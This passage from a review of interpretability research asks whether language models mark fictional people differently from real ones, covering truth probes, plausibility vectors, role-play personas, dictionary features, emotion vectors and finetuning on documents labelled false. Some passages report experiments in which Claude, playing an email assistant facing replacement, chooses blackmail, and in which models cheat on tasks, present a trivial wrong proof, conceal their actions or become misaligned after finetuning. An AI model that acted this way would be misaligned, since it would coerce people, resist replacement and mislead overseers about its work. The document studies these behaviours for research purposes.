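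For drugs, synthetic claims disturbed the probe more than fiction did, as they did with prompts. For cities, fiction disturbed it more, and for words the two hardly differed. In the last row, meaningless random numbers moved the boundary about as much as the meaningful sentences did, so we can learn little from these small rates about how models represent fiction. The general finding that unfamiliar material is more disruptive than familiar fiction rests mainly on the prompt results.

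The results also depend on the probe. Dies and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler probe that uses only the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. With this probe, random numbers caused far more retractions than any kind of sentence. They attribute this to the probe rather than the models.

None of the fictional claims is about a character. People do appear in the true word definitions, in sentences such as "Johnson is a lexicographer", and in ten of the models a cluster of retracted statements involved ambiguous proper names of this kind. Many people are called Johnson, and the sentence does not specify which one. It therefore resembles a statement about "my neighbour Anna" more closely than the claims about Bikini Bottom do, although a model could have learned about Samuel Johnson from its training text.

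### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Readers can recognise much fiction by the events it describes. If a character flies without a machine, a reader can tell that the text is fantasy without recognising the character's name. A model could in principle use the same cue if it represents which events are possible.

The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to whether it distinguishes impossible events from possible ones. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 sometimes assign a higher probability to sentences about impossible events, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket, than to sentences about merely unlikely ones. Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance. The word "brake" is easy to predict in a sentence about a car, even where it makes no sense,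 because the two words are closely associated.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* looked for the distinction in the activations instead. It sorts events into four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is inconceivable, because yesterday isn't something anyone could use. For each pair of categories, the researchers took sentences that differ in a word or two and averaged the differences between their activations *h* at the final full stop. The result is a direction *v* of the kind used for steering, which they call a modal difference vector. One such vector might come from pairs like "Someone built a bridge out of steel" and "Someone built a bridge out of soup". To test it on a new pair, such as chilling a drink with ice or with fire, they compute *h·v* for both sentences and check whether the ice sentence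 gets the higher value. Each test compares the two sentences in a pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

The new pairs came from other collections and were of different types from those used to build the vectors. Some described biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings, whereas the original sentences broke laws of physics. Others were designed to mislead. One type used the same words in a different order ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"). Another paired an unlikely event (a traveller funding scientific research) with a nonsensical one whose words are related (a microscope funding scientific research).

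In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability for every pair of categories, sometimes by a wide margin. They handled both types of trap, while sentence probability handled reordered words but consistently failed on related ones. Results were mixed in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

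The distinctions appear in the same order as models get larger, as layers get deeper, and as training proceeds in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. Inconceivable events separate from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

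The vectors also track how people judge events that aren't clearly possible or impossible. The researchers used each sentence's position along three of the vectors to predict what share of adults would call the event possible. The examples below use Gemma 2 9B, and the last column shows the same prediction made from sentence probability alone.

| Someone is about to… | Adults who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
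|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. The vectors separate the two and place staying awake for five days between them. The adults were divided on the five-day case.

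Some evidence suggests that models use these directions. When the researchers added them to the activations of two small models, the continuations became stranger. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk", but steering it towards "impossible" produced "video game" and "snake". The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and some of the other continuations were fragments or nonsense, so steering may partly just disrupt the text.

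Michael Lepori, who led the work, says in Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". That fairly describes a distinction between ice and fire. The paper's claim that models represent the difference between real life and "mere fantasy" goes further, because fantasy in that sense covers only a small part of fiction.

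### Implausible, false and fictional

In *Madame Bovary*, a doctor's wife has affairs and runs up debts, and a vector for plausibility would place nearly every sentence of the novel with ordinary life. The study's own examples have "someone" as their subject, which removes any clue about who the person is and leaves only the event. Plausibility, truth and existence can combine in almost any way:

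| Sentence | The event | The statement | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Bovary ran up debts | Probable | True only in the novel | Fictional |
| Gandalf came back from the dead | Impossible | True only in the novel | Fictional |
| Lightning struck the park ranger Roy Sullivan seven times | Improbable | True | Real |
| Arthur Conan Doyle trained as a lawyer | Probable | False: he trained as a doctor | Real |
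| Marie Curie walked through a wall | Impossible | False | Real |

A perfect truth probe would group the statements about Doyle the lawyer and Curie walking through the wall together as false, though both people existed. A perfect plausibility vector would group the statement about Emma Bovary with the one about Doyle. Neither would separate the two fictional characters from the three real people.

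Impossible events are still some evidence of fiction, because text about people who come back from the dead is more often fantasy than reporting. A model that relied on this cue would recognise Gandalf as a character but miss Emma Bovary. More worryingly, it would misclassify Roy Sullivan, because it would be most inclined to treat real people as invented when something extraordinary had happened to them. It is unknown whether any model relies on the cue this way. *Is This Just Fantasy?* tests how models represent events, and the steering experiment looks only at which events they go on to describe.

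### Playing Darwin

Models can also be asked to play fictional characters. When a model answers as a character, it states things that it would deny in its own voice. Internally, it might keep the two apart or temporarily take on the character's view of the world. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests this with characters whose beliefs are on record. It is hard to say what Voldemort is supposed to believe, as the researchers point out, but historians know a good deal about what educated people believed in 1882.

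The main experiments use 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false today but which the person would probably have accepted. It also wrote 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are false today and which the person would have rejected too. For Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is era-believed, and a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth is era-false. Because both kinds of statement are false today, present-day truth can't explain a difference between them.

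The probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements taken from *The Geometry of Truth*. To make scores comparable between models, the researchers rescale them so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

*rescaled score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)*

For example, if false statements average −2 and true ones +2, a raw score of −1 becomes (−1 + 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.25. If a model fully adopted Darwin's view of physics, the aether statement should score near 1.

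The researchers induced the personas by describing the character in the system prompt, supplying up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or finetuning models on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it further on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they examined models finetuned on bad medical advice. This finetuning can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The results for Llama 3.3 70B follow.

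| Training | Rise in truth score for false claims | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After finetuning on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its replies to questions about who it was. But the false statements that the character would have believed hardly moved towards the true end of the scale. They scored 0.43 after finetuning, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. The finetuning accounts for only 0.05 of that 0.43. The rest is presumably because errors that people once accepted resemble truths more than random falsehoods do.

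The challenge in the table was a single follow-up, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." When the model playing Darwin was challenged on its claim that the aether pervades all of space, it replied that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. It gave up the claim in character, so the retreat wasn't simply a failure to keep up the role. When challenged, the same kind of model maintained 64.9% of the statements that were true both then and now, but only 0.5% of the era-false ones. It was also somewhat more likely to maintain statements with higher truth scores, which suggests that the probe scores and the behaviour partly reflect the same thing, though the correlation is weak (0.21).

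Role-play does affect the probe's scores somewhat. With a persona in the system prompt, raw truth scores fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but era-believed statements fell less (0.91) than era-false ones (1.88). Part of such a gap has little to do with the persona. When the researchers replaced the biographical questions and answers with unrelated encyclopaedia facts, Llama still showed a gap about 40% as large, while the smaller Qwen3-8B showed none.

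### Two records, one of them Darwin's

A model that plays Darwin without adopting his physics must still work out what Darwin would say. The researchers trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction is almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so information about what the character would endorse can vary without any change along the truth direction. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and colleagues, which found that models represent other people's beliefs as well as their own.

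This is the closest any statement probe comes to showing that a model represents a character's view of the world separately from its own. However, the language model that wrote the statements had different instructions for each set, so the second probe may partly detect differences in style or subject. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a right angle between two directions is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds.

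In the models trained on bad medical advice, by contrast, the largest shifts were on historical claims that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators. These rose by 0.29 and 0.27 in Llama, while ordinary factual errors rose by only 0.01. The truth direction also moved, and its cosine with the original direction fell to 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after finetuning on 300 in-character answers. The researchers suggest that the medical training changed the model's representation of the world, while ordinary role-play only selects a character the model can already portray.

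That contrast is less clean than the table suggests. The medically trained models were tested on different false statements from those used for the personas, and denying a famine is quite different from believing in the aether. The 56% covers 13 topics, including harmless controls, and the medically trained models defended false claims at high rates in all of them. In the paper's appendix, the researchers therefore interpret this part of the result as general stubbornness. However, the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers gave a character model the same amount of training as the medical one, 7,049 examples' worth, its truth scores rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the medical model. It stood by 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the medical model.

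Open Character Training falls in between, and its measured effect on what the model represents as true depends on the probe. At one late layer of Llama, it raised era-believed statements above era-false ones by 0.20 when measured with a probe refitted to the trained model, but by 0.04 with the original probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting both measurements, since a difference in the refitted probe's result can come from a change in the model or in the probe.

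Other role-play experiments have found bigger effects. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed scripted conversations to a model, including one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Answers to general questions kept roughly their original positions along the direction that normally separates factual answers from non-factual ones, but answers to questions about the subject of the conversation reversed positions, so that factual answers looked non-factual.

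A reversal of this kind can happen even if the model still represents the truth elsewhere. In honest text, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are usually the same, so a probe trained on honest text could be reading either. If it reads the model's upcoming answer, its output will flip when the model plays a part. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends training probes on deceptive examples as well as honest ones where labelled examples exist.

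The two studies are compatible if role-play doesn't affect general knowledge, such as Darwin's physics, and mostly affects claims specific to the conversation, such as whether Anna next door has broken her wrist. The probe's readings are least stable on these conversation-specific claims.

Darwin was also a real man, so the study does not test whether a model still represents the character it plays as invented. Its full list of 30 personas includes ten fictional characters, among them Sherlock Holmes and Gandalf, and gives "The Force binds the galaxy together" as an example of what C-3PO would believe. But the paper gives no separate results for these characters. The main experiment comes closest to testing existence with a statement about the aether, which does not exist. The paper labels that statement false, whereas Dies and colleagues would label a statement about a non-existent city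 neither true nor false, so two truth probes can be trained to classify statements about non-existent things differently.

### What a truth score leaves open about a person

Nutter and colleagues found that truth probes on statements of existence separated real from made-up entities only weakly. Sentences about what a person did could provide indirect evidence when paired with their negations. If Marie Curie existed, either "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" or "Marie Curie did not win a Nobel Prize" must be true. For Ilse Vantreave, the invented name, neither is true in the sense that Dies and colleagues use. A probe that reliably recognised "neither" could therefore hint at non-existence by rejecting both a statement and its negation.

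Such a test would need a probe trained on negated sentences, because *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites earlier work in which a direction learned only from affirmative sentences did not separate truth from the presence of "not". The test would also go wrong in two ways that matter when it is applied to people.

For well-known fiction such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, a model's training data contains many statements that Holmes lodged in Baker Street and none that he lodged in Brighton. If the test is whether a probe accepts the Baker Street statement and rejects its negation, statements about Holmes will pass as easily as statements about Marie Curie. The probe may be detecting what is usually written about Holmes, which can be consistent even though he never existed.

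If Anna is a private person, the probe will probably reject both "Anna broke her wrist" and its negation until the user mentions the wrist, which would wrongly suggest that she is invented. After that, the probe may only be detecting what is in the conversation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to a context from factual correctness, and notes that following a false context is acceptable when the goal is faithfulness but not when it is correctness. A probe that measures faithfulness would give the same high score to Anna's broken wrist and a fictional character's.

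## Dictionary features for fiction and emotion vectors taken from stories

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could reveal a marker for fictional people if a model has one. Public dictionaries include features whose descriptions mention fiction.

### Two features with promising descriptions

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the dictionary features of open models, lists a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the feature's description, "references to fiction or fantastical elements", and the examples that follow include fantasy settings and fictional characters. GPT-4o mini described another feature on the site, in layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as "phrases related to the distinction between reality and fiction".

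A feature that fits either description might respond to genre words such as "wizard", to talk about fiction such as "based on a true story", or to fictional characters themselves. Only the last kind would be a reality mark. The passages that most activate each feature would help to tell which kind it is, but both entries show "No Known Activations" instead, even though the features do activate. The GPT-2 feature is active on 0.05% of tokens, or roughly 1,600 of the 3.1 million in the sample.

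The entries also list the word pieces that each feature makes more likely to come next. For the GPT-2 feature, the list starts with "astical" and includes "astically" and "asia", all of which could complete a word beginning with "fant". None of the top ten pieces is a character's name. This suggests that the feature is for words like "fantastical" rather than for fictional characters like Emma Bovary. The Llama feature promotes "Chip", "VM" and "STORAGE", which have nothing to do with fiction. These pieces don't support the feature's description, but they don't refute it either, since most of the model's 32 layers come after layer 7 and can transform the signal.

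### Why a label is weak evidence

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how features are labeled automatically. A language model reads samples of text that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples, and the correlation between prediction and measurement is the label's score. A wrong label can still score well. If nearly all the characters in the samples appear beside words like "kingdom" and "sequel", for example, the label "fictional characters" will predict the activations well even if the feature responds only to those words. The procedure also does not measure how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

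Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier researchers had compared step-by-step reasoning with other text and called the features that differed most "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they found the words that activated it most, such as "wait" or "therefore", and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

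For the remaining candidate features, a language model wrote counterexamples, both passages that activated the feature without containing reasoning and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No candidate passed all the tests.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours such cues. A common type of penalty on active components makes an autoencoder subtract a fixed amount from each component's strength and drop any that fall below zero. Suppose that amount is 0.5. A cue word that contributes a strength of 3 along one direction keeps 2.5. If everything else about a piece of reasoning also has a total strength of 3, but spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction has a strength of only 0.3 (since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3). All 100 are dropped, so the dictionary keeps only the cue. The researchers present their version of this calculation as a simplified motivation for the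 experiments, since real training is messier.

The 45% to 90% range applies to reasoning features, and nobody has measured the equivalent for fiction. But fiction has the same structure, in that genre words recur across fantasy novels, while what makes Emma Bovary a character is spread over everything the model has learned about her. A dictionary could therefore easily contain a feature for "wizard" and none for fictional people, even if the model distinguished fictional people from real ones.

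Steering can help check whether a feature's label is right. When Templeton and colleagues turned up a feature for transit infrastructure, Claude's advice on reaching a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic method on Llama 3.1, but found that its effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble telling thematically similar features apart. That would be a serious obstacle here, because features for fantasy, novels and characters would be active on many of the same passages.

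### Features for writing as someone else

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found better-tested features related to fiction in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared the model replying as its usual assistant, replying as one of four personas, and writing a story. The personas were Jamy, a janitor; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. To exclude features that only detected the wording of the instructions, they rephrased the instructions. For stories, they also gave the model an opening to continue, without asking for a story.

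Two features in layer 9 stood out, and a later check on Llama 3.1 8B found a similar one. The table gives the share of samples in which each was active at least once.

| What the model was writing | Gemma feature 4360 | Gemma feature 133 | Llama feature 101460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reply | 7.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Jamy, a janitor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jane, a teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
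| Factory robot | 90.8% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Poppy, a dog | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continuation of a story opening | 20.5% | 100% | 85.8% |

Turning the Gemma features up made the writing more literary, while turning them down made the model sound like an assistant attempting a story, often with an introductory remark. Danilov and colleagues call the state that these features help produce Immersive Simulation Mode.

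The features mark a style of writing rather than whether someone is real, as feature 133 shows. Jane and Poppy are both fictional, but the feature is active in all of Poppy's samples and fewer than half of Jane's. The researchers attribute this to Jane's style being the closest to the assistant's.

The feature also appears in ordinary conversations without role-play. It was active in 23% of the samples for stress and 16.2% of those for anger, and the assistant's reply sometimes became theatrical when it was active. When the user's emotion concerned a third party, as in a worried message about "my neighbour Anna", the average was only 0.8%. The tone of such a message would explain why it rarely activated the feature, whether or not Anna exists.

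### Testing a feature for fictional people

A test that separates fictional characters from the usual signs of fiction needs characters in realistic prose and real people in fantastical settings. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a name can reflect only the text up to that point. In "Lincoln fought the vampires", the model processes "Lincoln" before it reaches "vampires". The passages below therefore put the setting first, and the last three columns show how different kinds of feature should respond at the name.

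| Passage | Genre feature | Feature for talk about fiction | Fictional-person feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draper wanted his money, and he wrote again to Emma Bovary | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| The vampires reached the river, and there stood Abraham Lincoln | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The demon reached the bridge, and there stood Gandalf | Active | Inactive | Active |
| The critic hated the novel's heroine, and he wrote again to Gustave Flaubert | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
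| The university wanted its report, and it wrote again to Marie Curie | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The Bovary and Lincoln passages are the decisive cases, because a genre feature and a fictional-person feature give the same results on the Gandalf and Curie passages. All the names are famous, so the feature for unrecognised names doesn't affect the comparison. The Lincoln passage is still ambiguous, because novelists have written about Lincoln hunting vampires, and a feature that is active at his name might be marking a fictional version of him. Asking the model afterwards where the historical Lincoln was born, with the feature turned up and then down, would help to show whether the feature applies to the man or to the scene.

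The criteria that Ma and colleagues use for reasoning features also apply, with little change, to a fiction feature. Inserting "wizard" or "chapter" into a news report about a real person should not activate the feature, and rewording the sentence about Emma Bovary should not deactivate it. Turning the feature down might make the model describe Bovary as a historical woman, but it should not change what the model says about her debts and marriage.

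The test should also include random directions as a control. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma with 50 random directions in layer 9, and 36 of them changed the text consistently enough to pass the check applied to the real features. None of the 36 produced the literary or assistant-like effects of the real features, so the control is informative if researchers look at how the text changes, not just whether it does.

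### Emotions learned from invented people

A model might represent a fictional character's distress in the same way as a real person's, even if it marks the character as fictional. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). For this paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which characters experience one of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

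Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the recipe in detail. There were 12 stories for every combination of emotion and topic, with 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for sadness, for example, is

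*v(sad) = average over sad stories − average over all stories*

They then removed the components that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since those components probably had little to do with emotion.

Suppose a model adds a component *f* to its activations whenever it reads fiction. All the stories are fiction, so *f* is in both averages and the subtraction removes it. The resulting emotion vectors would contain no sign of a reality mark even if the model had a strong one. If an emotion vector is equally active for a character and a real person, this shows only that the emotional part of the representation is similar.

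Hollowell repeated the procedure on a version of Gemma 2 27B without assistant training. The largest component of variation among the vectors accounted for 26.7% of the total, compared with about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Training as an assistant is therefore not necessary for this structure. However, Claude wrote the stories for this study too, and Hollowell cautions that the vectors describe emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) varies the author by using separate sets of stories from two open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, but both sets are still fiction. Vectors derived from diaries, letters or medical interviews would provide a more direct comparison with real people.

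### The same vector for a character, a user and the assistant

The vectors also work on text other than the stories. When Anthropic ran them over a large and varied collection of documents, each was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a message in which a user reports having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As they raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

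In a blackmail experiment, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The same "desperate" vector was active when Claude read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet and when Claude, as Alex, considered its own position and decided on blackmail. Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as mostly local, meaning that they reflect whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at that point. If Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own at the end.

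*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and that the directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. The model therefore has some way of recording whose emotion it is, at least within a conversation, even though different people's emotions can share a vector.

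The vectors are less precise about this. For 52.6% of the emotions in Hollowell's replication, the most active token was a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word. For 36 emotions it was a digit, typically from a tag such as "NAME_1", which the compilers of a set of chatbot conversations had substituted for people's names. These emotions, including embarrassment and gratitude, mostly concern relations between people. The activity on these tags may be a quirk of the data, or the model may be gathering emotional information where a person's name belongs. Either way, "NAME_1 was overjoyed" could describe somebody's colleague or a character in a story that the user requested.

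These results are good evidence that models use much the same directions to represent emotion in stories and in conversations presented as real. They are weaker evidence about people who exist, because the executive is invented and the researchers wrote the message about Tylenol. The experiments compare ways of presenting a situation more than they compare fictional with real people. A direct test would put the same overdose into a user's message, a news report and a short story, and measure the "afraid" vector in each. If the response were weaker for the story, some signal about how the situation was presented would be affecting the emotion vector.

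Steering with emotion vectors changed what the assistant did. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate amounts of "angry" also increased blackmail, but with large amounts the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. On programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, "desperate" increased cheating and "calm" reduced it. Steering also changed which of two activities the model preferred, and pleasant emotions made an option more attractive.

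None of these experiments measures how the model treats someone else who is desperate. A model might represent Anna's pain and a character's pain in the same way and still urge only Anna to see a doctor. It might also represent both accurately and help neither, as a skilled manipulator could.

### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may reflect how a model represents the structure of a situation, rather than emotions. This structure would include how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone. Because people describe situations in emotional language, a vector built from emotional stories would partly align with these properties. Steering with it would then work to the extent that it also shifts the model's representation of the situation.

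The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the model was stuck on a task, activity on the "desperate" vector rose, and it fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, the model tried to prove something unprovable and settled on a trivial trick. Activity on the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris argues that these changes are more naturally read as tracking the model's progress through the task than as tracking an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. This argument is not decisive, because a student who wrongly believes that a proof works is also pleased with it.

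Some of the steering results fit the situational view better. In tests of destructive behaviour, a vector for paranoia, an unpleasant emotional state, had the same restraining effect as one for perfectionism, a personality trait. Peiris suggests that both shift the model towards a situation that calls for care. Adding the "desperate" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased cheating, though the reasoning sometimes stayed composed. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the behaviour, more of it should be visible. Anthropic interprets the same result as an emotion influencing behaviour without showing in the text, which is possible but makes its account harder to refute.

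Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported dictionary features for those episodes, including ones for concealment and strategic manipulation, but no emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, the representation that mattered would not be one of emotion.

That test concerns the model's own conduct. For the people a model reads about, the two accounts make different predictions when someone's feelings don't match their circumstances. If one patient receives a fatal diagnosis calmly and another panics at a harmless spider, a vector for fear should be more active for the second patient, and a vector for danger should be more active for the first. The Tylenol result cannot distinguish the two accounts, because only the dose changed and a dangerous dose is also frightening.

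On either account, the same vector could be active for a character and a real person, either because both are afraid (if it tracks emotion) or because both are in danger (if it tracks the situation). A novelist can put a character in the same danger that a user reports.

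## What models learn from text labelled as fiction

*Madame Bovary* never states that Emma Bovary is fictional. A model can learn to predict the novel's words without learning this, since the words would be the same whether or not she had lived. If the model does learn that she is fictional, the information must come from elsewhere, perhaps from articles about the novel, a label on the text, or differences in style between novels and reports.

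### What novels add to an encyclopaedia

Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. They then tested both on hidden words in 100,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that were in neither training set.

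The Wikipedia version was right slightly more often (65% against 63%), but the version trained partly on novels did consistently better on about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "could". It did worse on personal names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among its five worst words relative to the Wikipedia version.

A pronoun refers back to someone already in the text, so predicting pronouns requires keeping track of a person from one sentence to the next. Roland and So conclude that fiction improved the model's ability to track people's identity over a stretch of text. That skill is equally useful for fictional characters like Emma Bovary and real people like Marie Curie. The result for names is harder to interpret, because the mixed version was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, which alone could have made it worse at predicting names in Wikipedia articles.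 The pronoun result does not have this problem, since the mixed version did better despite having less Wikipedia text.

On passages from unseen novels, the mixed version guessed 66% of the hidden words and the Wikipedia version 54%. In samples of fifty sentences, the Wikipedia version produced election dates and chart positions, while about half of the mixed version's sentences involved dialogue. The mixed version clearly learned from novels how their characters talk and behave, but neither test measures whether it learned that those characters do not exist.

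### Clues about the source

A model could learn to separate novels from reports without anyone labelling them, if it learned which documents belong together. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests a method that puts each document's web address in front of it during most of training. For example, the address of a text about Tim Cook of Apple helps to distinguish a meme from a biography or a financial report. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters learned more efficiently this way. After replacing the addresses with scrambled codes in some experiments, the researchers concluded that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model might therefore learn that the stories on a fan-fiction site form a group without seeing the word "fiction", although the study does not test this for characters.

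Most models have to infer a text's source from the text itself, and single sentences from a realistic novel give them few clues. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models judge claims by their truth or by how true they sound. The researchers first showed a model obvious cases, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested it on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the model switched back and forth between the two ways of judging instead of improving steadily.

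### Training on documents marked as false

An explicit label should be a much clearer signal than style. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect* with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python.

For each claim, the researchers generated a varied set of documents that treated it as true. The Sheeran set includes Reddit threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. The researchers then added several sentences of warning before and after each document. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) quotes a warning that calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". In a stricter version, warnings also appeared immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

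The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, including some designed to detect whether the copy was only repeating the words. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
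| Documents with warnings, as training data | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, as training data | 92.4% |

Training on unlabelled documents raised the model's belief in their claims by about 90 percentage points, compared with about 86 for labelled ones. Repeating the warnings around every relevant sentence made little difference. Yet the model mostly rejected the claims when the same labelled documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings but failed to learn from them during training.

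Labelling the claims as fiction worked no better. On the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the researchers tried four other kinds of label, including one that presented the claims as fictional and one that gave them a 3% probability of being true. Belief rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind of label, whether the labels appeared only at the ends of the document or around each relevant sentence.

Most of the six claims describe invented deeds of real people. Sheeran exists, so a model that has learned about his invented gold medal is right to keep marking him as real. Its mistake concerns the event, as it would if it took a remark that Tolstoy made up for Napoleon as history. One claim involves an invented person, Brennan Holloway, whom the documents describe as a dentist in Portland. Penman repeated the training with the Holloway documents on the smaller Qwen3-8B. After training on the version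 with warnings, none of the model's answers in the final stage of the run treated the content as false.

Two changes to the documents weakened the effect. When the warnings also gave the correct facts, for example that Noah Lyles won the 100 metres, belief fell to 39.9%. When the researchers wrote new documents that put the denial inside the sentence ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold"), belief fell to 0% for the Sheeran claim and 7% for the claim that Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Even a model that learned this denial perfectly would have learned only that a man called Brennan Holloway has some other job.

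Models can also learn to misbehave from examples that they are told not to follow. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model became misaligned at rates comparable to a model trained on conversations without the warning, though this did not always happen with other models.

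### Why the label is lost

Finetuning rewards a model for predicting the documents, which it can do well without believing them. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on the heavily labelled documents together with 150 questions whose answers did not accept the eruption. The model learned to deny the eruption when asked. Its average prediction error on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the questions, so learning to deny the eruption did not make its predictions worse. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again.

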